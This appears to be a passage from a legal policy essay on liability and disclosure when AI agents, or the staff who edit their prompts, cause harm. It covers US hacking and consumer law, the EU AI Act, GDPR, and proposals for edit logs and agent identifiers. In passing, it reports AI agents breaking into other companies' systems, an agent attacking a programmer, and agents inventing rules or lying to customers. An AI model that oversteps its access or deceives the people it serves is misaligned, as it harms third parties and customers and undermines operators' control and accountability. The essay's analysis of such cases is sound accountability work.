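An earlier FTC proposal comes closer to covering hidden edits. On July 1, 2026, the agency published a draft policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC suggested that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers for ideological aims it doesn't disclose. The instruction that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump seems to be a good example, although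 the government requested the statement mainly because of developers who change their models' answers to comply with state laws. The kettle shop's edit has no ideological aim, but a shop could still be deceiving customers under the ordinary rules if it promises an impartial review of every claim while its manager has told the agent to refuse most of them.

### Why hacking law may not reach as far

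Criminal law is harder to apply because it often depends on what someone intended. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Johnson adds that under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Two law firms that considered the summer's incidents found the question open. Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime, but that the matter is more complex when there is no such person. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company is exposed to liability when the bad "actor" is an agent.

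Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He argues that only the first company whose agents broke into another system could say it had not known they were capable of it. This is a good argument for calling later incidents careless or even reckless, but it is weaker as proof of intent, since a company can know that its agents sometimes break into other systems without intending them to break into a particular one.

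A company's claim that its agents acted alone is therefore nearly useless as a defense against the FTC or a customer in California, but valuable against a prosecutor. If Ferguson were right that people told the agents what to do, the prosecutor would have much less difficulty. An executive who orders an agent to break into a particular company's servers is in roughly the same legal position as one who orders an employee to do it.

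Some people are trying to close the gap. In September, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, not damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable when agents hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The law professor Paul Ohm wants Congress to let victims of agents' attacks sue developers and deployers under the hacking law (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). For deaths and serious injuries, he recommends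 strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.

### Vicarious liability and agents without intentions

Ohm told the Senate that reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The substitution works because employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. American courts also apply a version of this rule to corporate crime.

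The rule covers many acts that the employer never approved, so blaming a "rogue employee" is a weak defence for a firm. If the shop's manager is allowed to edit the agent's instructions and abuses that power, the shop will normally have to pay. Air Canada's claim that it was not liable for its servants or representatives contradicted this rule.

The rule fits an AI agent less well, because it requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and an AI agent is not a legal person that can commit one. Some wrongs also require a state of mind. A clerk who knows that a customer's claim is valid but tells her it isn't, so that the shop can keep her money, may have committed fraud, for which the shop is liable. If an agent writes the same message without anyone's encouragement, the shop can reply that nobody there knew it was false. A firm could then escape some kinds of liability by replacing its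 clerks with software.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin try to prevent this in a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*. They regard AI programs as agents that create risks for others but have no intentions, at least for now, and argue that the law should judge them by objective standards. A court could presume that a program intended the foreseeable results of what it did, or it could ask whether the conduct met a standard such as reasonable care, which requires no intention. In both cases, the people and companies behind the program would be responsible. Ayres and Balkin also argue that a business should not owe its customers less care just because it has replaced a person with a program.

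A court could judge the false message about the refund by asking whether a reasonable clerk with the same order record would have sent it, and would no longer have to determine what the agent knew. This is an advantage because a model's apparent beliefs are poor evidence, as the replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack showed.

Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* criticises a related approach, in which a court asks whether a human who took the same actions would have broken the law. Agents can do things that people can hardly do at all, so judges and jurors may struggle to imagine a human equivalent. For example, it is difficult to say what a reasonable person would have done as the 412th agent to join the attack on Hugging Face.

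Ayres and Balkin's approach can still work in many cases despite this objection, because a court can compare the company with other companies instead of comparing the agent with a person. Courts regularly decide whether a business took reasonable precautions. This comparison works less well for wrongs like fraud, which depend on what the speaker knew when making the statement.

### Where the choice still matters

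Staff edits to an agent's instructions would still matter under objective standards, because the manager who makes them has intentions even if the agent may not. If she writes "refuse valid claims and tell customers the law is on our side", a lawyer can argue fraud from her words without making any claim about the agent's mind. If she writes only "be alert to fraud" and the agent starts lying, the customer probably has a claim for carelessness rather than fraud.

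That difference affects how much the shop might have to pay. In California, punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating for the loss, require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A company pays them for an employee's act only if someone senior, such as a director or an executive who sets policy, took part in the act, authorised it, later approved it or knowingly kept on a dangerous employee. A branch manager's secret edit might not be enough, but if head office learns of the edit and leaves it in place because refunds have fallen, a jury might treat that as approval.

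Who pays under a contract between companies can also depend on who made the choice. A supplier may promise to indemnify the shop, covering its costs if a customer sues over the model's behaviour, but such promises often exclude harm caused by the shop's own changes or instructions. The shop then wants to show that the agent made up the rule, and the supplier wants to show that it came from the manager's edit.

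Insurance gives the shop a similar motive. Californian law does not allow insurers to cover losses from an insured person's wilful acts, but carelessness does not release them from paying. So unless its policy excludes AI altogether, the shop is better off if the refusals came from the agent or a clumsy edit than if its owner deliberately ordered them. AB 316 probably doesn't prevent the shop from blaming the agent in a suit against its insurer, because the ban applies to defendants facing a claim for harm, and the shop would be the plaintiff.

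A shop that may not blame the agent in a dispute with a customer can therefore still have good financial reasons to blame it elsewhere. But if its lawyers claim in one dispute that the manager had nothing to do with the rule, and in another that her rule was sensible business policy, each opponent could use the other claim against the shop.

### People working behind a product sold as AI

Investors also care about autonomy because software that doesn't need a person for every order can serve a million customers at little extra cost. Two federal cases from 2025 concern companies accused of selling human work as AI. One consists of criminal allegations and the other of a regulator's findings in a settlement, so they have very different legal standing.

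Nate was a shopping app that promised one-tap purchases on any retail website. In April 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of Nate's founder, Albert Saniger (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors allege that he told investors the AI could buy things without human intervention except in unusual "edge cases", and raised more than $40 million partly on that basis. They say the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. In late 2021, according to the indictment, Saniger also had engineers build simple bots to help the contractors, although he had told people that Nate did not use bots.

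The charges are securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors must prove that Saniger knowingly deceived investors, so they emphasise claims that he restricted access to the internal page showing the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret. The stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), filed a parallel civil suit. The indictment followed a 2022 report in The Information that the company was using human labour (Fortune, 2025). No outlet appears to have reported a plea or verdict since, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted.

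Presto Automation sold a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that the company had misled investors between November 2021 and May 2023. Presto claimed in five filings that its product eliminated human order taking. But the first version of its own technology only turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India then typed in every order. A later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

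Presto meanwhile told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. The figure counted only intervention by the restaurant's own staff, so an order typed in by a worker in Manila could count as needing none. Presto's executives knew this was a problem, and in January 2023 one of them warned that "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans". The company's own technology was therefore completing 0% of orders alone at that time. A later version managed about 30%, but only after the misleading statements had been made. Some of the high rates came from a supplier's system, which Presto had presented as its own technology.

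The SEC did not have to show that Presto meant to deceive anyone, because its order rests on a section of the Securities Act that a company can violate through carelessness and on rules about accurate reports and internal controls. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them. It agreed to an order not to break these rules again, and the SEC imposed no civil penalty. Presto had already lost its Nasdaq listing in 2024. A week before the order, Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had bought its assets and would continue the business privately as Presto Phoenix.

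In both cases, people did the work that investors thought software was doing. A staff edit is different because the agent still does the work after the manager has told it how. A company whose staff occasionally correct its agent has not faked anything, but it may have misled investors, depending on what it told them. For example, one worker taking orders would disprove the claim "eliminates human order taking", while "AI-powered" is almost impossible to disprove.

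Of everything in these cases, Presto's 95% figure would be the easiest for sellers of AI agents to imitate. A seller might report that its agent ran a customer's shop for a month without intervention, counting only interventions by the shop's employees and leaving out the seller's own engineers, who rewrote the instructions every night. Investors would credit the agent with the engineers' work, much as Presto's investors credited its software with the work of people in the Philippines. If someone sued over something the agent did, the plaintiff could also quote the claim as proof that the seller had chosen to leave the agent unsupervised.

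## European law on who answers for a changed AI system

In the European Union, as in North America, a firm can rarely escape responsibility by blaming its AI. But some of people's rights under EU law apply only if software made the decision without real human involvement, and some of a firm's duties depend on whether it changed the software.

In a hypothetical case, a Dutch furniture retailer licenses a newly released hiring agent in January 2028. The agent reads job applications, scores them from 0 to 100 and drafts rejections for a recruiter to approve. In March, the head of recruitment adds a sentence to the system prompt: "Treat a career gap of more than six months as a serious weakness." A week later, the agent gives 54 points to an applicant who spent a year caring for her father. She would have scored about 70 with the old prompt. Because the cut-off is 60, the agent drafts a rejection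 and the recruiter approves it. The applicant never learns about this hidden edit to the prompt.

### Does the edit make the retailer a provider?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. A company that uses the system in its work is a deployer. Here the vendor is the provider, and the retailer, which operates the agent, is the deployer.

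The Act's Annex III lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. The vendor must therefore manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, document the system, and carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring systems, the vendor does this assessment itself. The retailer has lighter duties, such as following the vendor's instructions, monitoring the system and telling applicants about its use.

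However, a deployer can become the provider in three ways under *Article 25* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, make a "substantial modification" to one, or give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change after the system's release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The retailer's agent still ranks outside applicants for the same jobs, so its purpose is the same. The edit is therefore a substantial modification only if the vendor did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it affected compliance.

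If the vendor supplied a box for customers' own instructions, it must have expected edits in general, though perhaps not this one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses a similar case in which a personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's own settings page. The paper treats this as a grey area because the risks can change even though the code and training data do not. It also suggests that regulators' guidance should cover revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. The sentence about career gaps adds no new capability, which helps the retailer. But the paper also proposes checking whether a change significantly affects bias, and this one might, because women interrupt their careers to care for relatives more often than men do.

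A replay test could measure the edit's effect. Suppose the retailer runs applications from 100 women and 100 men through both versions of the prompt. The old version shortlists 30 of each, and the new one shortlists 18 women and 27 men. The edit has cut the women's chances by 40% and the men's by 10%, which would be good evidence that it affected compliance. The retailer has little incentive to run the test, since a bad result could show that it has become the provider. But not running it is no defence, because the definition depends on what the change did, not on what the retailer knew.

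A prompt has a clearer legal effect when it puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. In another of CERRE's examples, a company builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs and a job description to a general chat system with a prompt that asks for a ranking, and this makes the company a provider. A harmless ranking prompt can therefore change a firm's legal position more surely than a discriminatory instruction added to a purpose-built hiring agent. CERRE finds it less clear what happens when recruiters use a general assistant only to summarise CVs. It also doubts that the rule suits agents that take up high-risk work on their own, because nobody chose to deploy them for it.

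If the retailer becomes the provider, it needs a new conformity assessment, and the vendor stops being the provider of that particular system. Under the 2026 amendments, the vendor must still give the retailer technical documentation, warn it about known failures and provide access for testing. A vendor can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out any change that would make its system high-risk, but this helps little if the system was high-risk from the start.

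The vendor therefore benefits, and the retailer loses, if the edit counts as substantial. A low threshold could make a furniture company responsible for a language model it cannot inspect, while a high one would leave the vendor responsible for a system containing a sentence it has never seen. CERRE worries more about low thresholds, at least for general-purpose systems, where they could turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, though CERRE says its research is independent.

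Vendors can partly determine who answers for a changed agent. If a vendor assesses its agent for a wide range of customer instructions, more edits count as foreseen and the vendor remains the provider. If it assesses only a narrow range, more of the work falls to customers. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidance on substantial modification. Its draft guidelines from May covered only which systems are high-risk, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

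### Would the required logs show the edit?

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, but not for other high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The list includes the identity of the people who verified a match.

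The wording gives a regulator a decent argument that the logs must include prompt edits, since logs that omit changes help little in spotting substantial ones. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, also describes the logs as a way to capture events that could indicate significant modifications. The retailer could reply that its edit was minor, or that Article 12 covers what happens while the system runs, not changes to its settings. The article doesn't mention prompts or require a record of who changed a system or why.

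According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that they fall short of Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

For the retailer, much depends on what the log stores as "input". If it stores everything the model read, the new sentence appears in every record from March onwards, and anyone who compares two records can see roughly when it was added, but not that the head of recruitment wrote it. If the log stores only the application and the score, the model version is the same before and after, and the drop in scores looks as if the model caused it.

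Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the retailer may control few of them. Regulators can ask for logs, but the Act gives the applicant no right to see them. She also may not suspect anything until the six months are over.

The Act is stricter about changes by providers, which must have procedures for managing modifications and must describe relevant changes in their technical documentation. So the retailer's duty to document its edit is clearest if the edit has already made it a provider. A company that wrongly considers its edit trivial will probably not document it, and regulators will then have trouble showing that the edit was substantial.

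### The recruiter and the explanation

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them properly. It explicitly mentions automation bias. Overseers must be able to stay aware of this bias, interpret the system's output correctly and override that output. Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

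Awareness alone may not help much, since warning people about automation bias removed only some of their errors in experiments. Like the kettle shop's clerk, the recruiter may mistake her boss's rule for the software's judgment. She arguably can't interpret a score correctly without seeing the current prompt, but Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to show it to her.

Under Article 86, the applicant can require the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if they significantly affect someone who considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a person made the final decision, so the recruiter's click does not remove it.

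The retailer might truthfully reply that the system scored the application at 54, mainly because of a career gap, and that a recruiter then rejected it. This reveals the rule but suggests that the software came up with it. The article doesn't specify whether the system's "role" includes staff having told it what to penalise. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. By that standard the retailer should mention the edit. Otherwise the applicant may waste her time arguing that the software misread her CV, when she could be disputing the company's policy.

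### What applies already

If the same edit had happened in December 2026, most of these duties would not have applied yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | When it applies to a hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Limits on automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Since May 25, 2018 |
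| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (AI Act, Article 50) | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | August 2, 2026 on paper, but possibly of no use until December 2, 2027 |
| Logs, human oversight, deployers' duties and the rule on becoming a provider (AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19, 25 and 26) | From December 2, 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | For products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |

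The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendments left unchanged the dates they did not mention. They did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the right to an explanation should have applied since August 2026. But this right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. A firm could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could easily have postponed the right if they had wanted to. Both arguments are reasonable, so a firm could use its own to delay giving an explanation.

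Older systems get a longer exemption. If a vendor released a hiring system before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. According to a recital in the amending regulation, the release date is when the first unit of that type and model came onto the market, so a retailer that buys its copy in 2029 could still benefit. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant design change, though adding one sentence to a prompt probably wouldn't. Vendors replace models often, so many of these exemptions may not last long.

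### When a decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of these dates. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

There are exceptions for explicit consent, for decisions that a law authorises, and for decisions necessary to enter into or perform a contract. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to make a first selection. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the applicant can still give her side, contest the decision and demand that a person review it.

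Courts have made it harder for a firm to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by pointing to a human, as the retailer might point to its recruiter. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection, in which the agency could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

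In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined the human role more directly. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that specialist employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges did not, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The judges found that the human role was little more than symbolic, and that Uber owed drivers information about how the automated decisions worked.

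For the retailer, what the recruiter does matters more than her job title. Suppose 400 applicants score below 60, and she rejects 396 of them after an average of eight seconds each. The SCHUFA and Uber rulings would both help a rejected applicant. Her 99% agreement with the system is not enough by itself, since a careful recruiter would also agree with a good scoring system most of the time. The eight-second average is more damaging, because nobody can seriously assess a CV that quickly.

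### How attribution changes the applicant's rights

The retailer benefits from claiming that a person made the decision. If one did, the applicant cannot use Article 22 to demand a review or contest the result, and she would probably also lose the related right under Article 15 to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Data protection authorities warn in their guidelines that firms cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". But the applicant can't see whether the recruiter had any real part in the decision, and she may have to go to court to find out.

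Hidden steering complicates matters further. The rejection email is identical in all these situations:

| What happened at the retailer | Is it an automated decision under Article 22? |
|---|---|
| The head of recruitment writes the career-gap rule, and the agent rejects the applicant with no review | Yes |
| The same, but the recruiter approves without really checking | Probably |
| The same, but the recruiter reads the application and can overturn the score | Probably not, unless she relies heavily on the score |
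| The head of recruitment reads the application and messages the agent to reject it | No |
| The head of recruitment sees only the applicant's name and messages the agent to reject her | Probably not |

The decision counts as human only if a person considered this particular applicant. Writing the career-gap rule is not enough. People choose the rules of every automated system, including SCHUFA's formula, so Article 22 would never apply if it were. The distinction is not always clear. If the head of recruitment tells the agent to reject graduates of one small college, knowing that only one has applied, she has in effect rejected that person by writing a general rule.

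A message about a named applicant is different, because the agent only delivers a person's decision. If the applicant believes that software rejected her and complains under Article 22, the retailer can reveal the message it had hidden and argue in its defence that a person made the decision. Rejecting a candidate because of her name is the worst kind of human involvement, yet it may leave her with fewer rights under this article than a scoring system badly designed in good faith would.

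If the retailer told applicants that its software assessed everyone impartially, it admits by using this defence that the statement was false, and the GDPR separately requires companies to handle personal data fairly and transparently. The message is also likely to count as the applicant's personal data, since it is about her. She can request a copy of her data whether or not the decision was automated.

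She would need another way to find the general rule, because a sentence about career gaps isn't data about her. A Court of Justice ruling from February 2025 could help. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a cheap contract after an automated credit check, and the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. For the rejected applicant, those principles would include the career-gap rule. A company that considers them a trade secret must let a regulator or court weigh its interests against hers. But she is entitled to this explanation only if the decision was automated, so the retailer can avoid giving one by persuading a court that the recruiter really made the decision.

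The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so an essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. The right could still matter a good deal to applicants whose rejections went through a conscientious recruiter. It may not help someone whom the head of recruitment rejected by message, since the retailer can argue that it did not base that decision on the agent's output.

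### Product liability and the rejected applicant

The AI Act allows regulators to fine companies, but it does not create a right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does, by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet.

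These rules do not help the rejected applicant, because the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss, such as lost salary, is excluded, and according to the preamble discrimination alone is not enough either. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but a rejection email will very rarely cause that.

The directive could matter if the retailer's staff edited a different agent, such as one that directs robots in the warehouse. Suppose a manager adds a sentence telling it to reduce waiting times at crossings, and a robot then breaks a visitor's leg.

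A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes changes by others that the manufacturer authorises or agrees to. A vendor that invites customers to rewrite the prompt might therefore remain liable for what they write.

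If the manager's edit was a substantial modification outside the vendor's control, the retailer becomes the manufacturer once it puts the changed system into service. Whether an edit is substantial depends mainly on the relevant product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, an edit is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. The vendor and the retailer would have much the same dispute here as under the AI Act.

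The visitor would have better access to evidence than the job applicant. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, which could include old prompts and records of edits. The court must presume that the product was defective if a company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the visitor may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The companies can rebut all these presumptions. A company that never recorded its edits might also avoid the presumption that follows a refusal, because it can disclose only the evidence it has.

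The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed separately in 2022, fit the applicant's situation better. It was meant to help people who sue under national rules on fault, which can cover financial loss. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The applicant would still have had to establish the fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

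She can still seek compensation under the GDPR if the retailer violated it, but she has to prove that the violation harmed her. Her best claim is probably under discrimination law. A rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it, even if nobody intended the effect. The retailer therefore can't avoid liability by showing that the agent invented the rule. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer has to disprove it.

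She will find it hard to establish those facts when the rule is in a prompt she has never seen. In a 2012 case brought by Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had turned down twice, the Court of Justice held that rejected applicants have no general right to see the employer's information about the hiring process. But it added that a complete refusal to provide information can count in the applicant's favour. The retailer therefore takes a risk if it sends only a polite email and refuses to say more.

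## Proposals to disclose who changed an agent and when

The rejected job applicant would have a much better case if she knew who wrote the sentence about career gaps. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several kinds of disclosure that could help people like her. An operator could publish the agent's system prompt, or keep an edit log that records who changed the agent's configuration, when, what they changed and why. It could also give the agent an identifier that can be traced to the operator, or tell the person affected how much of the decision was the agent's own.

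### Publishing the system prompt

If the kettle shop published its agent's prompt, the customer could read that refunds on opened kitchen goods require proof of a fault, and she would know that the agent had not made up the rule. If she found only "be alert to fraud", she would have good reason to suspect that the rule came from the agent's interpretation.

Governments have started asking AI developers to share their system prompts. A memo from the White House budget office, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), gave US agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that contracts for language models require truthfulness and political neutrality. Vendors can disclose their system prompts as evidence of neutrality. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) made the memo mandatory policy for its own purchases. Under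 the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, developers of the riskiest models should give the system prompt to the teams that evaluate those models. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) found in *Prompt Governance?* that neither the US nor the EU approach requires a record of how the prompt changes.

Anthropic already publishes dated versions of the prompts for its Claude chat products. Neumann and colleagues compared versions and found that Claude's instructions on sexual or violent themes in creative writing went from being permissive to banning graphic content within months. xAI has published prompts too, though not always the ones Grok was running.

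Neither company's files would help the kettle customer. *Position is Power* (2025) describes prompts as a stack, with the model developer's instructions first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's. The manager's rule is in the middle layer, and only the shop can publish it.

### Keeping an edit log

Disputes are usually about the rules an agent had on an earlier day, but a published prompt contains only the current ones. Neumann and colleagues therefore recommend that operators save each version of a prompt and document the reasons for changing it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency plans similar change controls for the models, prompts and data sets in a trial of language models that assess procurement applications. Anthropic's page gives dates and wording, but not who made each change or why.

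Colorado has gone further than the federal memo or the EU code. In May 2026 its governor signed a law covering automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers must keep records of system versions, changelogs and material updates for at least three years. Businesses that use the systems must also keep records for three years, but PPC Land reports only that these "may include" version identifiers and changelogs. These businesses are the most likely to make a hidden edit, yet they seem to have the vaguer duty. The law would cover the furniture retailer's hiring agent if it were used in Colorado, but not the kettle shop's refunds.

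The shop could still keep a log voluntarily. Here is an invented one:

| Time | Who made the change | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 4, 16:20 | Model supplier | Model version 3.1 replaced by 3.2 | Routine upgrade |
| May 11, 11:45 | The agent | Memory note on the customer: "returns a lot" | Three returns since January |
| May 12, 09:02 | Store manager | Prompt: "Refund opened goods within 30 days" replaced by "Refund opened kitchen goods only with proof that they arrived faulty" | Too many returns |
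| May 12, 10:41 | Clerk | Live message on this claim: "Repeat complainer, hold firm" | None |
| May 13, 08:15 | Store manager | Limit in the refund tool cut from $50 to $30 | Monthly budget |

Suppose the agent refused the refund at 10:52 on May 12. The log settles some questions about the refusal and leaves others open:

| Question | Answer from the log |
|---|---|
| Had anyone changed the refund rule shortly before? | Yes, the manager, less than two hours earlier |
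| Did staff intervene in this particular claim? | Yes, a clerk, 11 minutes earlier |
| Did a person write the note about frequent returns? | No, the agent did |
| Could the lower payment limit have blocked the refund? | No, the manager lowered it the next day |
| Did the manager's edit change the outcome? | Unknown |
| Did head office tell the manager to make the edit? | Unknown |
| Did staff leave anything out of the log? | Unknown |

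Four of the changes came before the refusal, and any could have contributed to it. The manager's edit looks like the most likely cause, but the new model might have refused under the old rule too. Only a replay test can show how much the edit mattered. The log makes the test easier because it preserves the old wording and the model version, but the tester also needs records the log lacks. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 sets of runs, or 1,600 runs at 100 per set. The supplier may also have retired version 3.1 by the time of the test.

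Nor can the log reveal what the manager was really thinking. "Too many returns" is only the reason she typed.

### Identifying the operator

When an anonymous operator's agent attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh, he did not know whom to complain to. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching identifiers to agents' outputs, with an "agent card" that could name the user, the developer and the company running the agent. If people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could use its identifier to find the card and ask the company to investigate the agent or shut it down.

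*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs for individual instances of a system, such as one user's session, because two instances of the same product can have different instructions. The paper compares these IDs to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up its maintenance and incident history. An ID could contain or link to the system prompt, the agent's memory and earlier incidents.

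OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already uses a simpler kind of identifier. It digitally signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. Staufer and colleagues found no other product that did this among the thirty in the 2025 AI Agent Index, which was published in February 2026 and appears to be the latest edition. Seven published stable browser labels and network addresses that websites can use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. The index relied on public documents and on corrections from the companies, only four of which sent substantive comments, so it may have missed some identifiers. Companies may also have added others since the index's cut-off at the end of 2025.

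The signature proves that a request came from OpenAI's product, but not who told the agent to make it. A website would have to ask OpenAI, which presumably knows the account. That might be enough for a court or the police, but a volunteer like Shambaugh would probably get no answer.

The agent that attacked Shambaugh would also have been hard to trace this way because its operator ran it on their own machine and could have left out the identifier. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend that websites still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. A stricter site could turn them away, but that would give operators who want to stay anonymous more reason to pass their agents off as people.

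### Explaining a particular decision

A customer whose claim was refused mostly wants to know about that refusal. The shop might write to her: "Our manager introduced this rule on the morning of your claim. A clerk also told the agent to hold firm. The agent then refused, and nobody reviewed its decision." The shop could instead write "An automated system assessed your claim", which is true but would lead her to blame the software.

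Andon Labs gave something like a fuller disclosure when it admitted that staff had to remind Luna to act. Feng and colleagues propose a more general version that would list which of an agent's behaviours are enforced in code, which are only requested in a prompt and which are defaults.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* will require a business to describe the system's role in a decision that goes against someone, in plain language and within 30 days of the decision. Like the EU's right to an explanation, this may not force a firm to reveal that its staff told the system what to penalise. That depends largely on the standards the state attorney general must set for describing the system's role.

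The attorney general's office published an interim draft of the rules on October 6, 2026, and businesses objected. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. He complained that the office had given no figures on compliance costs, only a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1, 2027 as the starting date. A pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

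A statement could also include a number, such as the share of refusals that would not have happened without the manager's edit. But the shop would have to run a replay test for each disputed claim, which is hard to justify when the dispute is about a kettle. A plain account of who did what takes less work and is probably more useful to the customer.

### Objections to disclosure

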